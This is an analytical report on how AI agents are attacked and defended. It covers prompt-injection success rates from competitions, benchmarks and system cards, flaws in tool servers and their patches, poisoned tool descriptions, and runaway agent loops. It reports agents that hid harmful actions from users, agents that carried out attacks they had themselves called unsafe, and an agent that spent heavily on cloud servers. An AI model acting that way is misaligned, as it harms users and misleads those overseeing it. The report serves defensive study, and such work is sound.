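Attackers can usually try more than once. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of working, the chance that 200 attempts all fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%. The attacker therefore has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

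This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning a failure doesn't change the odds of the next attempt. Real results don't fit that assumption. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 was tested operating a graphical screen without safeguards, one attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached 79% after eight, and success would have been practically certain after 200.

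This is probably because some scenarios were much easier to break than others. Anthropic's later computer-use test had 14 scenarios. If the earlier test also had 14, attackers broke 11 of them (78.6%), some very quickly, and never broke the other three. With safeguards on, they broke 57.1%, which is 8 out of 14.

The results for Opus 5, again without safeguards, show the same pattern:

| | Coding | Computer use |
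|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 40 | 14 |
| Attempts (200 per scenario) | 8,000 | 2,800 |
| Attempts that worked | 0.56% | 0.54% |
| Scenarios broken if attempts were independent | About 27 | About 9 |
| Scenarios actually broken | 13 | 1 |

Opus 5 resisted almost exactly the same share of attempts in coding and computer use. But a persistent attacker could succeed in about a third of the coding scenarios and only one of the computer-use scenarios. In that scenario, about 15 of the 200 attempts worked, or 7.5%. Someone who uses the agent in a similar way faces a much higher risk than the average across scenarios.

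An average success rate across many attack texts also doesn't show how well the best ones work. Dziemian and colleagues, who ran the competition, reran a selection of the attacks that had succeeded in it. On the Claude and GPT models, at least half of these worked again on the model they had first succeeded against. If 10,000 agents read a page containing an attack, a text that works 0.5% of the time would hijack about 50 of them, while one that works half the time would hijack about 5,000.

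### The March 2026 competition

Most published rates come from AI companies or people who sell security products. The competition that Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026 is useful because many outsiders took part and all attacked the same set of models. Gray Swan ran it with several AI companies and the British and American government institutes for AI security. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The organisers hid the models' names so participants couldn't choose targets by reputation.

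Participants succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results, and Gemini in all 37.

These rates probably understate how often the agents did something harmful. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid this from the user in its final answer. Gemini carried out the action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and hid it in just over half of those cases. A user who loses money is harmed even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards.

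But the participants had advantages that real attackers usually lack. They could read the conversation leading up to the attack, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get only one turn, and warn against reading them as measures of security in real products.

Successes rose roughly in line with attempts for every model, so participants did not run out of texts that worked. The competition did not track repairs, so it doesn't test whether they use up the supply of flaws, as Rescorla's study of ordinary software did. Participants could also reuse successful texts, and variants of a single template succeeded against nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

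The competition also provides only weak evidence that more capable models are harder to fool. Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 means a perfect linear relationship in which the success rate falls as the score rises. With so few models, a correlation at least this strong would appear by chance about three times in ten. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks worked 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi.

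Within the Claude family, the more capable models resisted better. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5. But Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its raw capability. If so, resistance depends on whether developers work on it and won't necessarily improve just because models become more capable.

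### INFUSE

The competition gave each agent a single turn, but agents now often work through long jobs in which they read many files and messages. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in October, tested 19 models on 40 such jobs, including fixing faults and setting up software. The agents worked by typing commands. The benchmark used 56 prepared attacks, which hid instructions in places such as file names, settings and the output of other programs.

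Without defences, the attacks worked 19.6% of the time on average, ranging from 3.2% to 41.9% depending on the model. This average is higher than any rate in the competition, but the jobs, attacks and rules were all different, so this doesn't show that agents became easier to fool.

The lowest rate, 3.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, is also misleading. The model's runs hit a spending limit and stopped early, and the rate came from an AI judge that read the records of each run. When Nguyen and colleagues instead used software to look for concrete traces of an attack, such as altered passwords, the rate was 11.4%. They warn against treating the lower figure as evidence of resistance.

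Newer models were not consistently safer. According to the AI judge, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time against GPT-5, 12.6% against GPT-5.4 and 8.4% against the small GPT-5-Nano. The correlation between attack success and general ability was −0.28, about as weak as in the competition. GPT-5 often treated the injected instructions as a necessary part of the job, and it completed the user's task in 94.3% of the attacked runs. An agent's skill and diligence can therefore also help an attacker if the agent can't tell whose instructions it is following.

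The program around the model made a large difference. Nguyen and colleagues took 456 cases in which an attack had worked in their simple test program and replayed them in Claude Code and Codex CLI, where only 102 (22%) worked again. Part of this drop may be chance, because they replayed only attacks that had already succeeded once, and such attacks don't always succeed twice even on the same model. Still, a rate measured in one program may not hold in another.

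Explicit warnings in the agent's instructions also helped. On a set of jobs where agents were especially vulnerable, warnings cut the average rate for five models from 58.2% to 14.3%. Warnings had a much smaller effect on leaks of system prompts. With the warnings, however, one model, Gemma-3-12B, completed noticeably fewer of its users' tasks. The comparison used the same 20 attacks throughout, so it doesn't show how well the warnings would work against attackers who had adjusted to them.

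### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has published more figures on injection than most companies, but they don't form a single series. In August 2025, it reported that attacks on Claude for Chrome worked 23.6% of the time across 123 test cases without mitigations, according to Willison (2025). Anthropic later tested an improved version against an automated attacker that tried and combined many known techniques, and the rate was 1%. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes that rate as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. Both the safeguards and the attacks had changed, so the drop from 23.6% to 1% doesn't measure how much the model improved.

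The Decoder reports that attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100 in Gray Swan's earlier test, which is separate from the ones Anthropic used in 2026. Anthropic also used Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark for several releases. According to the reference page *Gray Swan*, the two companies corrected some of the benchmark's grading around the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, which makes results from before and after the correction hard to compare. Anthropic has since dropped the benchmark because its models were scoring near the maximum.

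The Opus 5 card gives a fairer comparison because it reports four models on the same tests. These are the rates without additional safeguards and with extended thinking, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it acts:

| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser | Gray Swan attacks, within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% | 2.6% |
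| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% | 2.0% |

Figures are comparable within a column but not across columns. The first three columns show the share of all attempts that worked. The last shows the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts, using 1,130 attacks that people had found in 28 new scenarios.

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the attack success rate fell about thirteenfold in coding and computer use and more than eightfold in the browser. But no model was best at everything. Sonnet 5 was more resistant than Opus 5 to browser attacks but less resistant to computer-use attacks. Browser attacks worked on Mythos 5 eight times as often as on Opus 5, even though Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5, and Anthropic says that Opus 5 is not more capable overall than Fable 5.

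Extended thinking had no consistent effect either. For Opus 4.8, turning it off raised the attack rate in coding from 7.03% to 17.44% but lowered it in the browser from 31.5% to 17.8%. A customer who turned thinking on because of the coding results would have made the browser agent easier to hijack.

Fable 5 scored 2.8% on the Gray Swan attacks, close to Mythos 5's score. Anthropic released the newest version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Its system card again has a section on prompt injection, but any figures in it could be added to the table only if Anthropic kept the same attacks, number of attempts and safeguards.

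### OpenAI's figures

The most useful comparison for OpenAI's models comes from a competitor. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports how three versions of GPT-5.6 and the older GPT-5.5 did on the Gray Swan attacks:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

Attacks were ten times as likely to succeed against Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, as against Opus 5, and Sol was barely more resistant than GPT-5.5. A single attempt against Sol worked 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts did against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so this difference in testing would tend to favour OpenAI.

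But Anthropic chose which results to publish, and it helped Gray Swan build the benchmark, as did other AI companies and the two government institutes. The figures also describe models reached through a programming interface, so they don't measure how often an attack would succeed in ChatGPT or Atlas, where OpenAI can add its own checks.

OpenAI also trains models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red, much as it had trained Atlas against attacks its own AI had found. GPT-6 kept the secret code in the October audit of system prompts, but that result does not show whether this training made it more resistant. The audit tested direct requests from a user, and a model that refuses those may still follow an instruction hidden in a web page.

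### What zero out of 129 means

In Anthropic's browser test, the attacker had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios. Without additional safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 11 scenarios with extended thinking and 15 without it. With a set of safeguards called auto mode, none succeeded.

Auto mode adds two layers. The first, which Anthropic calls probes, inspects what the agent reads and flags text that looks like an injected instruction. The second is a classifier that blocks tool calls it judges dangerous. To succeed, an attack has to fool the model and get past both layers. If each layer missed one attack in ten and their mistakes were unrelated, only one in a hundred would get past both. More would get through if the same wording tended to work against both layers.

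The safeguards account for much of the result. Without them, attackers broke Mythos 5 in 71 of the 129 scenarios, but with auto mode on, no attacks on it succeeded either. About 406 of 1,290 attempts on Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, and one succeeded with auto mode. If auto mode stopped the same share of the roughly 48 attacks that worked on Opus 5 without safeguards, about 0.1 would get through. Zero is therefore the most likely result for Opus 5 even if auto mode still has the gap that let one attack through to Opus 4.8.

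A sample of 129 scenarios also can't rule out rare failures. Even if attackers could break 2.3% of all such scenarios, about one in twenty random samples of 129 would contain none they could break. These scenarios are also not a random sample of what people do with browser agents.

The 0% rate applies only to people who use auto mode. Claude Cowork, the product tested, always runs the probes but runs the classifier only in auto mode. Anthropic published no browser rate for the probes alone, so the rate without auto mode is probably between 0% and 4.3%. The test also measured attacks that reach the model through what it reads, so it would not reveal a flaw in the browser extension's own code, such as the missing check on forged clicks.

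### The case that the improvement is real

Boris Cherny of Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2026), called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" and was more excited about this than about any of its test scores. The evidence for a real improvement over Opus 4.8 is good. The attack success rate fell in coding, computer use and browsing, and on attacks that outsiders had found. Opus 5 probably did not just learn to recognise the browser scenarios, because Anthropic kept them out of its training.

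The tests were also harder to withstand than most real attacks in some ways. Anthropic let attackers practise on the test scenarios and gave them many attempts at each. A real attacker may not know how the target has set up its agent, and each failed attempt is another chance to be noticed.

Other companies have improved too. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. This comparison somewhat favours the newer model, since some of the attacks were included because they had worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

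All of this is mitigation, since Opus 5 still reads outside text and the user's request in the same input, and some attacks still work when the safeguards are off. Mitigation can prevent a lot of harm, though. If an attacker needs ten times as many attempts, many attacks will no longer be worth the trouble. But as Dziemian and colleagues point out, even a low rate of successful attacks is a meaningful risk for agents that process thousands of outside messages a day.

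### Attackers who adjust, and tests that age

A defence can do well against known attacks and fail once attackers study it. Dziemian and colleagues cite 2025 work by Nasr and colleagues, whose adaptive attacks got past defences with reported attack success rates near zero. Anthropic cites the same work in the Opus 5 card and warns that fixed collections of attacks can create a false sense of security.

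Some of Anthropic's tests are less adaptive than they may seem. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the latest ones. The test therefore checked Opus 5 for its predecessors' weaknesses more than for new ones. If Shade had practised on Opus 4.8, the test also exaggerated the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. In the computer-use test, by contrast, the attacker practised on the test cases themselves.

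For earlier models, Anthropic also reported results from a live bug bounty, in which people attacked the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the company published the card, so the card lacks results from the test most likely to reveal weaknesses specific to the new model.

In February 2026, attacks on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment failed every time, even with 200 attempts and no safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In July, attacks on the later Opus 4.8 worked 7% of the time with extended thinking and 17% without it. The newer model may have been weaker, the attacker may have improved, or the scenarios may have become harder. Whatever the reason, the February result did not mean that Anthropic had solved injection for coding agents.

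Tests also lose value when companies learn from them. After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues gave the AI companies the successful attacks on their own models to help them improve their defences. This is a good use of the data, but a model trained on those attacks may then improve more on similar tests than against new kinds of attack. The organisers plan to run new competitions every quarter, with new scenarios and models.

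A new test can also find weaknesses that older ones miss. *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor's benchmark built around long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor says that no other known benchmark has recorded a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding such weaknesses, but if this attack is genuine, Gemini is not safe just because it resisted the attacks in every other test.

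Training on more attacks may not solve the problem either. Researchers reported in November 2026 that it can leave agents easier to hijack. So a company that relies on an automated attacker for training examples, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red, can't judge the training by how many attacks it covered or how well the model resists those same attacks afterwards. It has to also test the model on kinds of attack that were left out of the training.

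## Flaws in tool calling and their patches

Even a model that resisted every injection could be connected to a faulty tool, such as one that doesn't check file locations. This is an ordinary software error that a programmer can correct. But the inbox assistant's mail tool may have no error to correct and still send the contract to a stranger, because the newsletter misled the model that called it.

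Exploiting some flaws takes both a misled model and a software error. In 20 of the 41 flaws that an attacker could exploit only through a model, Ma and colleagues found that the software ran code or expressions the model had written. In seven others, the model chose a tool or filled in its input in a harmful way. The 41 flaws took more work to repair than the 75 ordinary ones, with patches changing a median of 43 lines compared with 14.

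### LangChain's experimental package

LangChain is a widely used open-source library for connecting models to data and tools. In early 2023, one of its components answered maths questions by having the model write Python code, which the program then ran. Anyone who could influence what the model read could therefore run their own code on the machine. The flaw entered the CVE catalogue that April with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, according to *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE.

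Researchers soon found similar flaws in other components. On 21 July, LangChain's co-founder moved the affected components to a section called "experimental". They included PALChain, which also ran Python written by the model, and a component that ran database queries. Chase (2023), in *remove CVEs*, described the change as making "Zero changes to functionality". Ten days later, in "Goodbye CVEs, Hello langchain_experimental", LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved all components that raised CVEs into a separate package.

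Moving the components out of the main library protected developers who installed only that library, because they no longer had them. Developers who followed the migration guide and kept using PALChain still had the same flawed code, in a different package. LangChain (2023) warned in the new package's introductory file that parts of the code could be dangerous outside a sandbox, but left users to provide one.

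LangChain also tried to repair PALChain by checking the model's code for forbidden operations before running it. Attackers could bypass this check with a Python function it did not prohibit, according to Debian's *CVE-2023-44467*. LangChain extended the check, but in February 2024 it proved incomplete again. GitLab's *CVE-2024-27444* (2024) lists eight Python names that could bypass the extended check, including the function from the first bypass.

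A list of forbidden names works only if it includes every dangerous one, and Python code can perform the same operation in many ways. A sandbox avoids this problem because it limits what the code can access, however the model writes it.

The separate package did not prevent new versions of the mistake either. In October 2023, LangChain added another maths component, which passed the model's output to a function that could run it as code. The flaw became public in September 2024, according to GCVE's *Langchain Experimental*. LangChain had said it hoped the separation would let it accept experimental features faster. That is a reasonable aim for a research package, but accepting features faster also makes it easier to add unsafe code.

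### The 24 MCP vulnerabilities

Many of the first flaws in MCP software were old mistakes. He and colleagues rated 21 of their 24 catalogue entries (87.5%) as critical or high. In 18 (75%), the software passed input to a file path, a command or a parser without checking it properly. Four involved inadequate access control, and three came from gaps in the protocol itself. (Two entries had more than one cause.)

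Eleven of the flaws were in servers, eight in client software and five in the kits that developers use to build both. A flaw in a kit can spread to every project built with it. For example, before version 1.24.0, the official TypeScript kit did not turn on a protection that stops a malicious web page from reaching an MCP server on the user's own computer. Each project built with an earlier version remained exposed until its developers adopted the new one.

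He and colleagues examined six of the flaws in detail. None required a new attack technique, and programmers already knew how to prevent all of them. He and colleagues blame much of the problem on the protocol, because it left input checks and authentication largely unspecified and so let each developer make separate security decisions.

He and colleagues also warn against generalising from 24 records. The sample contains only publicly disclosed flaws, and people may be more likely to report severe ones. For 20 of the records, the sources gave only the year of disclosure, so the data can't show whether the rate is rising or falling. The researchers did not test whether the patches worked.

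The severity ratings are uncertain too. He and colleagues count two flaws in Anthropic's git server as critical, but both also have medium ratings. The security company Intruder's page *CVE-2025-68145* lists one flaw at 9.1 (critical) under one version of the standard rating system and 6.4 (medium) under a newer version. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025) lists the other as medium. If both counted as medium, the share of critical and high flaws would fall from 87.5% to 79%. The finding about unchecked input doesn't depend on these scores.

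### Anthropic's git server

Git is a program that stores a software project and its history in a repository. Anthropic's git server lets a model read and change repositories through MCP. An administrator could configure the server to use only one repository, but the server never checked the location in a tool call against that setting. A model misled by a web page or a project file could therefore make the server open other repositories on the same machine.

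The security company Cyata reported this on 24 June 2025, and Anthropic classed the report as merely informative the next day. According to Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server*, its researchers then looked for more direct harm and found that the server also passed unchecked input to git commands, which could destroy files. An attacker could also run code if the user had connected a file-writing tool. Cyata sent a second report on 6 July. Anthropic reopened the case on 24 July, accepted it on 10 September and committed a fix on 17 December, 176 days after the first report.

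Anthropic repaired the three flaws in different ways:

| Flaw | Repair |
|---|---|
| A tool could create a repository anywhere on the machine | Anthropic removed the tool |
| Tools ignored the limit to one repository | The server now works out the real location and checks it before running git |
| A tool passed unchecked input to git commands | The server now checks the input |

Removing the tool was the simplest repair, and users lost little because the server was meant for existing repositories. The location check is also a good repair because the server applies it just before acting. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the check also follows links between folders, so it rejects a path that appears to be inside the repository but leads elsewhere.

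A fourth flaw remained in the tool that adds files to a project's history, which did not check whether those files were inside the repository. A model could add a private file from elsewhere, and a later tool call could publish it with the rest of the project. Version 2026.1.14 fixed this by using git's own command, which rejects such files, according to GitLab's *CVE-2026-27735* (2026). Cyata had advised users to install version 2025.12.18 or later, but version 2025.12.18 itself had only the three earlier fixes.

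The patches probably fixed the reported errors, and users did not have to wait for models to become harder to fool. But the patches don't stop a misled model from reading or changing files inside the repository it is allowed to use.

### PraisonAI, path by path

PraisonAI is an open-source framework for building teams of agents. It can load extra tools from local files, and loading a file runs the code in it, so PraisonAI must not load an untrusted file without permission from the person running it. Its developers added a setting for this permission, but PraisonAI could load tools in several ways, and only some of them checked the setting.

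In *Beyond the Patch*, Garware (2026) used a harmless file to test two of these paths, the one in the original report and one that loaded tools through a template. With permission switched off, neither path should have run the file. Because a broken test could look like a successful patch, Garware also ran each path with permission switched on, when the file should run. If it did not, the test had failed to reach the right code, and Garware counted the result as inconclusive.

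The first two columns of results below come from Garware's tests. The last comes from *CVE-2026-47398*, an entry by the security company Rapid7 on two more places where PraisonAI loaded files without checking the setting.

| Version | Reported path | Template path | Two further places |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5.139 | Open | Open | Open |
| 4.6.31 | Closed | Open | Open |
| 4.6.32 | Closed | Closed | Open |
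| 4.6.40 | Not tested | Not tested | Closed |

Repeating only the original attack on PraisonAI 4.6.31 would have wrongly suggested that it was safe. The template path later got its own CVE number, with a title describing it as a bypass of the earlier patch. Version 4.6.32 closed both paths that Garware tested but left the other two open. Garware describes one of those as unpatched, although Rapid7 lists it as fixed in 4.6.40.

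GitLab's *CVE-2026-47398* (2026) lists four successive entries, starting with a repair in version 4.5.128. All four concern the same rule, that PraisonAI must not run local code without permission. The developers enforced this rule in one place at a time. A more reliable design would send every request to load a file through a single function that checks the permission. Developers would then have to make sure no new code bypassed that function.

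Garware's test called PraisonAI's loading functions directly instead of attacking a running server over a network, so it shows that the check was missing but not how easily an outsider could exploit the gap. Garware also chose the software by hand, and of the study's six cases, only PraisonAI had a second path that stayed open after the first was closed. The study therefore can't show whether incomplete patches are more common in AI tools than in other software, for which Lbath and colleagues cite a rate of roughly 7%.

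### Langroid's trusted mode

Langroid, another framework for building agents, lets a model write expressions for analysing tables of data. Its default mode restricts what these expressions can do. Langroid also had a documented trusted mode that allowed much more, including access to Python functions that could run other code. Two earlier security fixes strengthened only the default mode.

In 2026, a new CVE entry classed this access in trusted mode as a vulnerability. Langroid removed the access in version 0.65.2, and Garware found that a test expression could reach the dangerous functions in 0.65.1 but not in 0.65.2. Langroid had previously treated the behaviour as an accepted risk, so this change was the reverse of relabelling.

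Garware saw the same behaviour in much earlier versions but does not count the earlier fixes as incomplete, since they were never meant to cover trusted mode. This is fair to Langroid's developers, who had documented the mode. However, an application's developer may switch on trusted mode and put a customer's data at risk, and the documentation did not protect a customer who had never heard of Langroid.

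Langroid also has to distinguish a tool call made by the model from user text written to look like one. Version 0.65.2 accepted a call with a forged sender, and version 0.65.3 rejected it. Garware confirmed this fix and the one to trusted mode by sending input through Langroid's normal message handling, which is stronger evidence than calling the internal functions directly.

### Finding and installing the right version

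People who install software themselves need to know which version contains a patch. CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents, had a file-writing tool that could write outside its intended folder. The flaw's CVE record links to the fix but does not name a version that contains it. Other databases gave an inferred range of affected versions up to 1.10.2rc1, a test release, so the later stable version 1.11.0 appeared safe.

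Garware found that 1.11.0 still had the flaw but 1.11.1 did not. A company that relied on one of those databases could have installed 1.11.0 promptly, received no warning and stayed exposed. Garware did not test every release in between, so 1.11.1 may not be the first fixed version.

Small errors of this kind also appear in records for other tools. The advisories list 4.5.139 as the PraisonAI version that introduced the permission check, but Garware inspected the distributed files and found the check only from 4.5.140 on. Anthropic's git server was fixed in 2025.12.17 according to He and colleagues, while GitLab lists every version before 2025.12.18 as affected. For a flaw in the TypeScript kit that could stall a server, He and colleagues list 1.25.1 as both the last vulnerable version and the fixed version.

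It is harder to establish how quickly people install these patches. Neither Garware nor He and colleagues measured this, and Verizon's figure of 26% for known exploited vulnerabilities covers organisations' software in general. Download counts for each version could give a rough estimate, but they would miss copies installed earlier and never updated. Programmers may be especially likely to forget an MCP server on their laptop, since they might set it up once and afterwards see only the assistant that uses it.

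### Poisoned tool descriptions

Correct code and timely updates do not remove the second kind of flaw, in which a model misuses a working tool. In April 2025, the security company Invariant Labs described one version, called tool poisoning, in which a malicious MCP server includes instructions to the model in its tool descriptions. In Invariant's demonstration, a tool presented as a simple calculator led the coding assistant Cursor to hand over private keys from the user's computer.

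The user had approved the tool without seeing its full description. Invariant also warned that a server could change a description after the user approved it, and that one server's description could affect how the model used another server's tools. It recommended that applications show users the whole description, detect later changes and keep servers separate.

Ordinary software can detect changes to a tool's description by storing the approved version and comparing it with the current one. This would stop a harmless tool from becoming malicious through a new description, but not a tool whose description was malicious from the start. Showing users the description helps only if they read it and recognise the danger.

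He and colleagues advise developers to treat tool descriptions as untrusted and to clean them before using them in commands or generated code. This works when the description ends up in ordinary software. For example, Orval, which generates code from descriptions of online services, once copied part of those descriptions into its output unsafely, and its developers fixed this by cleaning the text. The problem is harder with a model, because it must read a tool's description to know how to use the tool. Cleaning can remove hidden characters, but it can't reliably separate a useful explanation from a harmful instruction.

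Applications also need to control which servers a user connects to. Dive, a desktop program that manages MCP servers, once let a specially made link install a server without adequate confirmation. Version 0.13.0 fixed this by requiring stronger confirmation, but users still have to judge whether a server is trustworthy.

### The GitHub MCP case

In May 2025, Invariant Labs showed that a trusted server could cause similar harm. GitHub, which hosts software projects, offers an MCP server that lets an agent work with a user's repositories. Invariant placed instructions in an issue (a message reporting a problem) in the user's public repository. When the user asked the agent to check the project's open issues, the agent read the message, collected information from the user's private repositories and published it in the public one.

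Each tool worked as intended. The agent had permission to read the private repositories and write to the public one, and the server carried out valid requests. Invariant therefore argued that GitHub could not fix the problem with a server patch alone. A location check like the one in Anthropic's git server would not have helped, because the user had given the agent access to all of these repositories.

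Invariant advised users to limit an agent to one repository per session. GitHub already let users create access keys that work only for selected repositories, and an agent with a key to a single public repository has no private code to leak. This contains the attack, but users have to set it up and give up some convenience, such as having the agent compare two projects.

GitHub later added a lockdown mode to its server. In public repositories, this mode shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the project. This closes the route that Invariant used, because a stranger's issue no longer reaches the model. But the mode also hides genuine bug reports that strangers submit, which are often why a project has a public issue list. It protects only users who turn it on, and someone with permission to change the project could still plant an instruction.

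### What the MCP specification requires

Later versions of the MCP specification addressed some of the gaps that He and colleagues describe. Since March 2025, servers that accept web connections have had to check where a request comes from, which helps block requests from malicious web pages. But the official TypeScript kit left its own protection off by default until version 1.24.0, so the rule helped only where developers turned that protection on or added their own.

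The June 2025 version tightened the rules on access keys. A server must verify that a key was issued for it, so a key meant for one service should not work at another. Servers must also validate the input to their tools. These requirements address ordinary software errors, and testers can check whether a server meets them.

The specification is less strict about misled models. Applications must get the user's consent before running a tool, and they should treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. But according to the specification, the protocol can't enforce these principles itself. The better rules on access keys would not have prevented the GitHub attack, because the agent used a valid key with the service it was meant for.

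### Patched agent skills

Developers can also extend agents with skills, packages of instructions, scripts and settings for a particular kind of task. An agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions, so a careless instruction can lead it to cause harm even if the skill's author meant well. *SKILLSECURER* (Mecca, Verna and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to examine 954 popular skills and flagged 168 of them (17.6%). Three reviewers checked 100 of the system's findings, and a majority confirmed 84.

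The system also wrote patches. Reviewers could assess complete patches for 75 of the confirmed findings and judged 65 of these effective. Mecca and colleagues then attacked five of the flagged skills in a closed test environment, using six models. They left the skills unchanged and put the attacks in material the skills were designed to read, such as web pages and support tickets. They counted an attack as successful only if it had an effect they could verify.

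The attacks succeeded in 13 of 30 runs with the original skills and in 3 of 30 with the patched ones:

| Weakness in the skill | Successful attacks before the patch | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gave other programs access to a logged-in browser | 3 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Ran web content as commands | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Ran code from outside contributors | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| Put unchecked text into a command | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
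| Sent a login credential to a third party | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

In the browser skill, the patch required the agent to show a warning and wait for the user to agree. DeepSeek V4 Flash skipped this step and ran the script immediately. In the skill that leaked a credential, the patch prohibited the leak, but did so in a troubleshooting section. Two DeepSeek models went straight to publishing and never reached that section. If the publishing script had blocked the credential from being sent, it would not have mattered which instructions the agent had read.

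The model also made a large difference. Claude Sonnet 5 resisted all five attacks on the original skills, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash each succumbed to four. Every model described the attacks on the second and third skills in the table as suspicious or unsafe, but some carried them out anyway.

The patches clearly helped in this test, but five skills are too few to estimate how well such patches work in general. With only one run for each combination of skill and model, some of the drop could be chance. An attacker who had studied the patched skills might also have found another way to exploit them.

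## Agents that run without stopping

An agent can run up a large bill by failing to stop, even if all its tools work correctly and nobody attacks it. Auto-GPT made this problem widely known. Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, released the open-source program in March 2023. A user gave it a goal, and it ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out and reading the result. By default it asked the user to approve each action, but it also had a continuous mode that skipped approval. Its documentation warned that an agent in this mode might run forever.

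### Why a loop may not end

An agent loop ends when the model judges that the task is done. For some tasks, this is hard to tell. If the user in the inbox example asks the assistant to make sure nothing important has been missed, the assistant can always open one more old email.

A failing action can also keep the loop going. Suppose the mail tool can't open the draft contract because of its format. After receiving the error message, the model may request the same file again. A person would probably give up after a few tries, but the program runs the tool every time the model requests it.

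Two agents can keep each other running in the same way. Anhaia's *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself* describes an agent that asked another for clarification, received further instructions, expanded its work and asked for confirmation, which led to more requests for changes. Each message looked like legitimate work. Neither agent could declare the conversation finished, and nothing outside them recorded whether they had answered the user's question.

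### What runaway agents have cost

That exchange reportedly lasted 11 days in 2025 and cost $47,000. Rapidflow Automation's *The $47,000 AI Agent Mistake Nobody Saw Coming* names Teja Kusireddy as the engineer who published the story. The story has become the standard warning about runaway agents. This kind of failure is plausible, but the amount is doubtful because the reported figures conflict. Anhaia gives weekly costs of $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, which add up to $25,658 over four weeks, not $47,000 over 11 days.

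Some users have reported smaller cases that they paid for themselves. In *URGENT*, a post on Google's developer forum, Ryan_L reported a call to the Gemini model that had continued for 37 hours and 41 minutes. Similar calls had occurred several times in a few days, and the bill came to several hundred dollars. A reply on the forum referred Ryan_L to billing support. *Unexpected Billing due to Infinite Loop Code Generated by Google AI Studio* reports that in June 2026 another user ran code that Google's own AI Studio agent had written, and the code called the model repeatedly when it met errors. Support referred that user to the forum.

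The most detailed case is from May 2026. An operator gave an agent a deadline for scanning DN42, a network run by hobbyists, and full access to an account with AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent chose to use five large servers and several other services, then ran its set-up instructions repeatedly, creating duplicates of everything. The operator noticed a day later, when AWS charged their card $6,531.30. AWS eventually reduced the bill to $1,894. Members of the network estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

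Logan Kelly of Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents, cautions that this account is based on a write-up by one network engineer, Lan Tian, and on the operator's statements. The operator concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might have chosen a smaller server, but the operator had also given this one permission to spend without limit.

### How the bill grows

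In the DN42 case the money went on servers, but more often the main cost of a loop is the text that the model reads. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the model rereads everything at every step, it reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 2,000 × *n* at step *n*. The total over *n* steps is 1,000 × *n* × (*n* + 1) tokens.

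A 20-step run therefore reads 420,000 tokens, and a 200-step run reads 40.2 million. At $3 per million tokens, the price Anhaia gives for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the short run costs $1.26 and the long one $120.60, not counting the model's output. The long run has ten times as many steps but costs about 96 times as much. If each step takes ten seconds, the long run takes about half an hour.

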